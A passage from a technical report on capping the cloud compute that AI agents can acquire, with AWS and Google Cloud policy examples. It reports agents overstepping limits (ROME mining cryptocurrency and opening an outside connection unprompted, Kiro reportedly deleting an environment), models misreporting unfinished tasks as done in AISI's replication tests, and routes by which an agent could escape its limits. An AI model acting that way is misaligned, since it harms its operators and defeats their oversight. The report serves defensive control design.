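AWS mainly advises customers to protect their credentials and use GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. The only SCP in its report blocks public links to Lambda functions. AWS doesn't suggest lowering quotas or using an SCP to restrict machine types, although either would have reduced the compute the attackers could take.

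### Agents with roles that people gave them

In December 2025, an AWS service stopped working in one region for 13 hours, and Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about why. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, four unnamed people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

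Amazon responded in February 2026 that user error, "not AI", caused the outage. It blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person making changes by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places that region in China. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

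The case is still relevant under Amazon's explanation, because a ceiling is meant to limit a role that allows more than its owner intended. Kiro could have used such a role whether or not its judgment was poor. But Amazon doesn't say what Kiro did, what the role allowed, or whether an SCP or a boundary applied to it. Neither account mentions any extra compute. Quotas limit only what an agent can add, so a quota wouldn't have helped if the problem was a deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which adds a check by a second person before a badly configured role can affect customers.

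The ROME case did involve compute. ROME is an AI model for coding and similar tasks. Its developers trained it on Alibaba Cloud using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, reports that during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems from the training servers, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

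The developers first suspected that a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker was causing the alerts. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, at times that matched when the agent was running code. The developers found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself, although none of its tasks called for them. It had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside address that could have given someone remote access to the machine.

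Neither a quota nor a rule on machine types would have prevented the mining. The GPUs were already running for a legitimate job, and they count the same towards a quota whatever they compute. An agent that has eight GPUs for its work can misuse all eight without making any request to the cloud provider. A network limit would have been more useful, because miners normally have to exchange data with outside computers. The agent's outside connection worked, so any network rules the developers had didn't block it.

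*Let It Flow* doesn't report how much GPU time the agent diverted, what cloud permissions it had or what quotas applied to the account. It also describes the network rules in too little detail to tell whether a sound rule failed or no rule existed. The developers responded by training the model on examples of safe behaviour, which changes how the agent tends to act without restricting what it is able to do.

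A program can also start without a cloud role and look for one. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that spent 10 days probing the deployment pipelines of major open-source projects, including some of Datadog's own. It ran its code in most of them and took full control of one project's repository. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, doesn't report that the bot reached a cloud account or obtained compute, though a pipeline with broad cloud permissions could have given it both.

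### Tests of obtaining compute from nothing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can obtain compute on their own, as one step towards copying themselves onto new machines. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published in April 2025, includes a task in which an agent signs up for an AWS account with simulated email and text-message checks. AISI simulated outside services such as cloud providers where it could. It also tested each step separately, so passing several tests didn't show that a model could complete the whole sequence.

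AISI gave seven models ten attempts at each task. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, or on 9 if only the hardest versions count. The models were good at navigating providers' websites and choosing a machine of the right size. They all failed an identity check that required a convincing fake document, although AISI expected better image generators to change that. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't begun, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate their ability.

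AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, appears to have the latest published results. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies of themselves on that compute and keeping access to it. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because a real agent would have to complete all the steps in order and undetected. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones can probably do more.

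These tests provide little evidence about SCPs or permissions boundaries, because neither applies to an account that an agent opens for itself. Such an agent has to pass the provider's identity checks, find a means of payment, and, to use GPU machines, get the new account's quota raised from zero. AISI doesn't say whether its simulated provider had a similar quota.

### Has a correctly set limit ever failed?

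The next table sorts the four incidents that involved a cloud role or cloud compute by what the reports reveal about the limits.

| Case | Missing or too loose | Seems to have held |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, November 2025 | Nothing blocked the GPU machine or the nine models, and the GPU quota was above zero | The separation between the member account and the management account |
| Mining campaign, November 2025 | Nothing blocked the launches until the quotas ran out | EC2 quotas |
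| Kiro, December 2025 | The permissions of the role, according to Amazon | Unknown |
| ROME, reported December 2025 | The training machines could connect to outside addresses | Unknown |

None of the four clearly shows an intruder or agent getting past a correctly set limit. The only such claim is Sonrai Security's report of an SCP bypass that uses long-term Bedrock keys. Sonrai sells security products, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If true, it concerns using hosted models, not launching machines. It would also affect a minority of companies, since Datadog found Bedrock keys at 17% of the organizations that use Bedrock.

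The lack of known failures isn't strong evidence that the limits work. When an SCP blocks a launch, the company has nothing to announce, and security firms mostly write about intrusions that at least partly succeeded. A failure could also go unrecognised if a report leaves out the SCPs in force, because readers can't tell that one of them should have prevented the damage.

A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published one in which an AI agent tries to obtain compute in an account with a sound SCP or boundary. Takayama's trial of AWS's DevOps Agent comes closest, but the agent requested the blocked firewall change only once and wasn't trying to get around any restrictions.

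*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) aims to score a policy's risk in light of an identity's behaviour. It uses 534 observations from controlled runs in a dedicated AWS account, and it drew on Hu and Khurshid's work in choosing the scenarios. The paper doesn't measure whether a ceiling holds, but it shows that researchers can stage such scenarios safely in a real AWS account, which a test of ceilings would also require.

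*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes an additional check on anything an agent acquires, such as a new machine with a role attached. Before the agent can use the machine, the system works out what the machine could do and what else it could acquire, and compares this with the agent's limits. The proposal builds on the providers' own permission checks. Its guarantee covers only resources registered with the system and depends on several assumptions about how a company sets it up. The paper doesn't offer a new test of whether agents can replicate.

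A useful experiment would give an agent a job that it can't finish within its limits, such as a training run that needs more GPUs than its quota allows. Otherwise the agent might never test the limits, and the experiment wouldn't show whether they hold. The researchers would record how much compute the agent obtained and what other ways of getting it the agent tried. Running the same job without the SCP would show how much difference the SCP made.

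### How many organizations use these limits

I found no good figure for how many AWS customers use service control policies (SCPs). Datadog's November 2026 survey found that 96% of the organizations it studied use AWS Organizations, the service that SCPs depend on, but a customer can use that service without having any SCPs that restrict anything.

Datadog's one figure on SCPs covers only their use for data perimeters, which are rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks. It found that 2.3% of organizations build data perimeters with SCPs, up from 0.7% in 2025. The share using SCPs for any purpose could be higher, because Datadog counted a policy only if it included one of a list of conditions on accounts, organizations and networks. The sample SCP for the Agents OU wouldn't count, because its conditions are about regions and machine types.

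About 47% of organizations write these rules into the policies of individual storage buckets, roughly twenty times the share that use SCPs. Companies seem much more willing to protect single resources than to set a rule for a whole account. If they treat compute the same way, many agents have carefully written roles but no organization policy limiting them, though Datadog didn't study that.

Datadog's most worrying finding for agents is that 14% of organizations, up from 9% a year earlier, run EC2 machines in the management account, which SCPs don't restrict. Datadog doesn't say how many of those machines run agents.

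All these figures come from Datadog's customers, several thousand organizations that pay for monitoring or security tools. They may be more careful than the average AWS customer, in which case SCPs are rarer elsewhere. Datadog gives no figures for permissions boundaries, lowered quotas, spending limits or Google Cloud's organization policies.

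## How would an administrator set up the limits for one agent account?

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fine-tune language models in an AWS account. The agent needs one p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight H100 GPUs, in Northern Virginia (us-east-1), and the team expects about 200 hours of training a month. The agent runs on a company server outside the account and uses a role called FineTuningAgent. The company provides the language model that powers the agent through another account, so the agent doesn't need access to Bedrock in this one.

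### Creating the account and its roles

The administrator first creates an organizational unit (OU) called Training Agents and a new member account inside it. The account starts with a GPU quota of zero. No other workload runs in this account, and no workloads or agents run in the management account.

Before attaching any restrictive policy, the administrator sets up a network, a storage bucket and three roles:

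- FineTuningAgent, for the agent.
- TrainingMachine, which lets software on the GPU machine read training data and save results.
- StopMachines, which a program in a separate security account uses to terminate machines.

The three roles share the path "protected/", a prefix that lets one policy cover them all.

### The SCP for the job

The first SCP describes what the job needs. The administrator attaches it to the account and leaves FullAWSAccess in place at every level.

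```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyTheseActions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": [
        "cloudwatch:*",
        "ec2:Describe*",
        "ec2:RunInstances",
        "ec2:StartInstances",
        "ec2:StopInstances",
        "ec2:TerminateInstances",
        "iam:PassRole",
        "logs:*",
        "s3:*",
        "servicequotas:Get*",
        "servicequotas:List*"
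      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyVirginia",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyOneMachineType",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
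        "StringNotEquals": { "ec2:InstanceType": "p5.48xlarge" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoSpot",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "ec2:InstanceMarketType": "spot" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement blocks SageMaker, Lambda, auto-scaling and every other service that can supply compute. Because it exempts only the EC2 actions it lists, it also blocks changing a machine's type, launching fleets and buying capacity in advance. The list omits the service that issues credentials for other roles, so the agent can't switch roles. The drawback is that the agent also can't use that service to narrow its own credentials with a session policy.

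The region rule needs no exceptions for global services such as IAM, because AWS generally treats requests to them as requests to Northern Virginia. A company that chose Frankfurt would need the exceptions in the earlier sample policy.

Purchases can commit the company to costs that no vCPU quota limits. By default, an account can buy 20 Reserved Instances (long-term commitments to pay for a machine at a discount) per month in a region, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas*. A third-party price list, Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, gives $34.68 an hour for a similar one-year commitment to a p5.48xlarge machine. At that rate, one commitment costs about $304,000 and twenty cost about $6 million. An SCP that allowed all EC2 actions would not block these purchases.

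### A second SCP to protect the limits

The administrator attaches a second policy to the Training Agents OU, so that it covers every agent account the company adds there later.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NoLargerQuotas",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "servicequotas:Request*",
        "servicequotas:*AutoManagement",
        "support:*"
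      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoLeaving",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "account:CloseAccount",
        "organizations:AcceptHandshake",
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
        "sso:CreateInstance"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectRoles",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:Attach*", "iam:Create*", "iam:Delete*",
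        "iam:Detach*", "iam:Put*", "iam:Set*",
        "iam:Tag*", "iam:Untag*", "iam:Update*"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/*",
        "arn:aws:iam::*:policy/protected/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first policy already blocks everything the second one does. The second is there because somebody will eventually have a good reason to widen the first, for example by adding IAM so that the agent can create roles. That change shouldn't also let the agent delete StopMachines.

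NoLargerQuotas blocks quota requests, support cases and changes to automatic quota management.

The NoLeaving statement copies BlockOrgEscape, which AWS applies to everyone in the "projects" of its new setup. It blocks leaving the organization, accepting another organization's invitation, closing the account, and creating a separate instance of AWS's sign-in service for employees. AWS doesn't explain why it blocks the last action, but a second sign-in system could let people into the account without the company's central team knowing.

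ProtectRoles resembles ProtectManagedRoles, the statement that protects AWS's own roles in that setup. ProtectManagedRoles covers roles whose path begins with "managed/" and blocks actions such as creating one of these roles or changing who may use it. It exempts one role, AWSManagedAccountManagementAccessRole, so that AWS can still make changes. That role is also under the protected path, so nobody else in the project can take it over by editing it.

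The company's version has no exempt role, so someone has to loosen both SCPs from outside the account before the security team can change any of the three roles. The company's version also covers the policies under "protected/", including the boundary.

AWS's published policies alone would be too loose for this agent, because they permit far more services and do not block quota requests or support cases. The NoSpot statement uses the same condition as AWS's rule for its free and paid plans.

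### The boundary, quotas and spending limit

The SCPs apply equally to all three roles, so the administrator adds a permissions boundary to give FineTuningAgent less than the others:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:Describe*", "ec2:RunInstances",
        "ec2:StartInstances", "ec2:StopInstances",
        "ec2:TerminateInstances", "logs:Get*"
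      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-fine-tuning",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-fine-tuning/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/protected/TrainingMachine"
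    }
  ]
}
```

The last statement prevents the agent from giving its machine the StopMachines role. The TrainingMachine role gets a tighter boundary, with access only to the bucket and the logs, because code the agent writes will run under it.

The administrator then sets the quotas:

| EC2 quota | Value |
|---|---|
| On-Demand P machines, Northern Virginia | 192 vCPUs |
| On-Demand P machines, every other region | 0 |
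| Spot P machines, every region | 0 |
| P5 Capacity Blocks | 0 |

Only the first differs from the defaults. Capacity Blocks are GPU machines that a customer reserves and pays for in advance. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* explains that they don't count towards the On-Demand quota, so they need their own. AWS Fundamentals, a site that lists AWS quotas, gives the default Capacity Blocks quota as zero for both the account and the organization.

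No SCP can stop AWS from automatically raising the quota of 192 as usage grows, so the program in the security account should count the machines every few minutes and terminate any beyond the first.

The company sets a monthly spending limit of $12,000, slightly more than the cost of 200 hours of training. A budget in the management account attaches an SCP that blocks new launches when spending reaches that amount, and an alert prompts the program to terminate whatever is running. A company with access to AWS's new spend limits could try those instead, after checking that the new setup accepts the company's own SCPs.

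AWS intends spend limits mainly for experiments and work that can tolerate a brief pause. Fine-tuning can usually resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model, if the agent saves it in the bucket. If the company turns on the early control that terminates expensive machines, AWS copies their attached network disks before terminating them. AWS doesn't mention copying the p5.48xlarge's eight built-in drives, so work saved only there could be lost.

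### The most the agent could use in a month

At $55.04 an hour, one machine running for all 730 hours of a month would cost $40,179 and provide 5,840 GPU-hours. With the $12,000 limit and a 12-hour delay before the program reacts, the earlier formula gives:

H = L / p + N × d = 12,000 / 6.88 + 8 × 12 ≈ 1,840 GPU-hours

The cost would be $12,000 plus 12 hours at $55.04 an hour, or about $12,660. These figures include only the GPU machine, so storage charges would use up part of the limit.

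Each row of the next table leaves out one control. A control counts as missing only if neither SCP blocks the action. The last column shows the same case without a spending limit.

| Missing control | What changes | GPU-hours and cost with the $12,000 limit | GPU-hours and cost without a spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1,840; $12,660 | 5,840; $40,179 |
| Machine-type rule | The agent uses a machine with eight B200s | 939; $13,367 | 5,840; $83,171 |
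| Region rule | Two more machines, if two other regions have quotas of 192 | 2,032; $13,981 | 17,520; $120,538 |
| Service and action list | One SageMaker machine, if SageMaker's quota allows it | 1,936; $13,420 | 11,680; $86,385 |
| Spot rule | One Spot machine, if the Spot quota is 192 | 5,955; $12,859 | 11,680; $52,246 |
| Ban on quota requests | Nine more machines, if AWS grants 1,920 vCPUs | 2,704; $18,605 | 58,400; $401,792 |
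| Role protection | The agent deletes StopMachines, if it has IAM permissions | 5,840; $40,179 | 5,840; $40,179 |

The prices come from third-party listings. Cloudchipr lists the B200 machine in Atlanta at $113.93 an hour, and Holori's *ml.p5.48xlarge* lists the SageMaker version of the H100 machine at $63.30. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much computing as an H100, so 939 B200-hours equal roughly 2,100 H100-hours. The SageMaker row assumes that the program can stop both training jobs and EC2 machines.

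If the spending limit works, most of the missing controls make little difference. The main exception is a control on Spot purchases. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* lists a lowest Spot price of $16.53 an hour in June 2026. At that price, $12,000 pays for one machine for almost the whole month, so a dollar limit allows over three times as much compute if the agent can use Spot. Without a spending limit, the ban on quota requests matters most.

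Removing only the boundary wouldn't change the maximum, because the SCPs and quotas already set it. The boundary protects the company's other data and keeps the roles separate. There is no sensible maximum to give if the rule against leaving the organization is removed, because an account outside the organization has none of its SCPs and may have different quotas.

Capacity Blocks could cost far more than anything in the table. AWS allows up to 64 machines in one block. A 48-hour block of 64 p5.48xlarge machines would cost $127,574 at the hourly rate of $41.53 per machine in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. AWS charges for the block at booking and doesn't allow cancellations, so a spending limit that reacts afterwards can't recover the money. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that the quota counts vCPUs across all active blocks in a region, so a block that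 large would need a quota of 12,288 vCPUs.

### A prepaid machine as the limit

Capacity Blocks can also tighten the limit if a human buys them. An administrator could reserve one p5.48xlarge for eight days in another account and share it with the agent's account, so that the On-Demand quota could stay at zero.

The agent would get at most 192 hours on one machine, or 1,536 GPU-hours, for $7,973. Neither automatic quota growth nor slow billing data could increase that, because AWS ends the block at a fixed time. The hourly price is also about a quarter lower than the On-Demand price. But the company has to book particular dates and pays for the machine even if the agent finishes early, so this suits a planned training run better than irregular work.

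### The same setup on Google Cloud

| Purpose | Google Cloud setting |
|---|---|
| Separate the agent | A project in its own folder, with no permission to create or move projects |
| Services | A list containing only Compute Engine, Cloud Storage and logging |
| Region | A constraint on resource locations |
| Machine type | A custom constraint that permits only a3-highgpu-8g |
| Amount | Eight H100s in one region, and "GPUs (all regions)" set to 8 |
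| No larger quotas | No role with quota permissions, and the quota adjuster turned off |
| Protect the limits | No Organization Policy Administrator role, and no permission to attach tags |
| Spending | A budget alert that starts a shutdown program in another project |

The project-wide GPU quota makes the number of GPUs simpler to control than on AWS, but spending is harder to limit without spend caps for virtual machines.

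### Why the limits shouldn't depend on the channel

These policies apply however the agent sends its requests, but AWS also lets an administrator write rules that depend on the route. When an agent uses one of AWS's managed MCP servers, AWS adds two context keys to each resulting request. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true for any managed server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP names the server.

Callers can't fake the keys. A company could deny RunInstances whenever the first key is true, but that wouldn't block a launch from a shell, because that request doesn't include the key.

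A stricter rule could require the key, so that AWS refuses any request the agent's role sends from a shell. One of AWS's sample policies does this for its Kubernetes service, allowing actions only through the matching MCP server. Such a rule would give the company a more consistent record of the agent's activity. But the agent could still launch as many machines through the server as its quota permits, and the rule wouldn't cover a different role.

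MCP servers that a company runs itself don't add these keys. The server's code can tag its sessions instead, but those tags are only as trustworthy as the code.

The keys are probably most useful here for monitoring. Once the company turns on logging of data events, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the managed server's name with each request the server makes. If the agent is supposed to use only that server, a request from FineTuningAgent without the server's name deserves investigation.

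### Testing the limits

A test from the agent's own role can mislead, because the role might simply lack the permission. The administrator should instead enter the account from the management account with OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which has administrator permissions but is still subject to the SCPs. AWS should refuse each of these requests:

- a p5.48xlarge in Ohio
- a p6-b200.48xlarge in Northern Virginia
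- a Spot p5.48xlarge in Northern Virginia
- a SageMaker training job
- a larger quota, a support case and automatic quota management
- the removal of FineTuningAgent's boundary.

EC2 can check permission for a launch without starting a machine. Testing the rule against leaving the organization is riskier, because the account would leave if the rule were faulty, so an administrator should run that test in an empty account under the same OU.

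The administrator also has to test requests that should succeed. AWS should launch one p5.48xlarge for the agent and refuse a second with a quota error, not an "Insufficient capacity" error. AWS bills for at least a minute, so a quick launch costs about 92 cents. If the company encrypts its disks, the launch may fail until the administrator adds certain AWS Key Management Service actions to the list of allowed actions.

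Finally, the administrator can lower the budget to a few dollars, leave a machine running and time how long the program takes to terminate it. The measured time can then replace the 12-hour delay in the formula.

### Watching for changes

The company should set alarms in the management account that go off when anyone edits, attaches or detaches an SCP, turns off the policy type, moves the agent's account or changes a delegation. The alarms should go to someone other than the person who normally makes these changes. A weekly check can compare the account's quotas with the expected values in the table above. AWS recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter, because developers tend to add permissions without removing old ones.

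AWS publishes a design for managing SCPs through a deployment pipeline, which records every change. A model on Bedrock summarizes the policy changes, and a person has to approve them. The approver should read the changed lines as well as the summary.

### What the limits cost, and when to loosen them

Under the machine-type rule, the agent must use a $55-an-hour machine even to unpack files. Adding one small machine type to the SCP would fix this, and the default quota of 5 vCPUs for ordinary machines would keep the extra compute small. The region rule is a more serious problem because if AWS has no p5.48xlarge available in Northern Virginia, the agent can't use another region, and a training run may wait for days.

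Approvals also take time. If each exception takes two people half an hour, ten exceptions a month take ten hours of staff time, plus the time the agent spends waiting. People who wait too often may look for ways around the process, such as giving the agent an engineer's role, which would be worse than a slightly looser limit.

AWS's reliability advice favors looser quotas. AWS warns that reaching a quota can threaten a workload's stability and suggests considering automatic requests for increases, according to a copy of the advice published by Cloudaware, a cloud management company. That is reasonable for an agent that runs a shop's website, where a refused launch could turn customers away, but delaying a fine-tuning job usually does much less harm.

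AWS re:Post recommends a quota buffer of 10–30%, which here would mean 211 to 250 vCPUs. That isn't enough for a second p5.48xlarge, so the company could add the buffer without giving the agent more GPUs, but the agent still couldn't start a replacement for a failing machine before shutting down the old one. Starting the replacement first would take a quota of 384 vCPUs, which would also let the agent run two machines all month unless the program in the security account terminates one.

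If delays become a problem, the region rule is a good one to loosen first. Permitting two more regions with the same quota would raise the maximum cost by about $1,300 a month as long as the spending limit works. The company could avoid that increase by having the program count machines across all three regions and terminate any beyond the first. Letting the agent request its own quotas would also save some staff time, but approving a single large request could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars if the spending limit failed.
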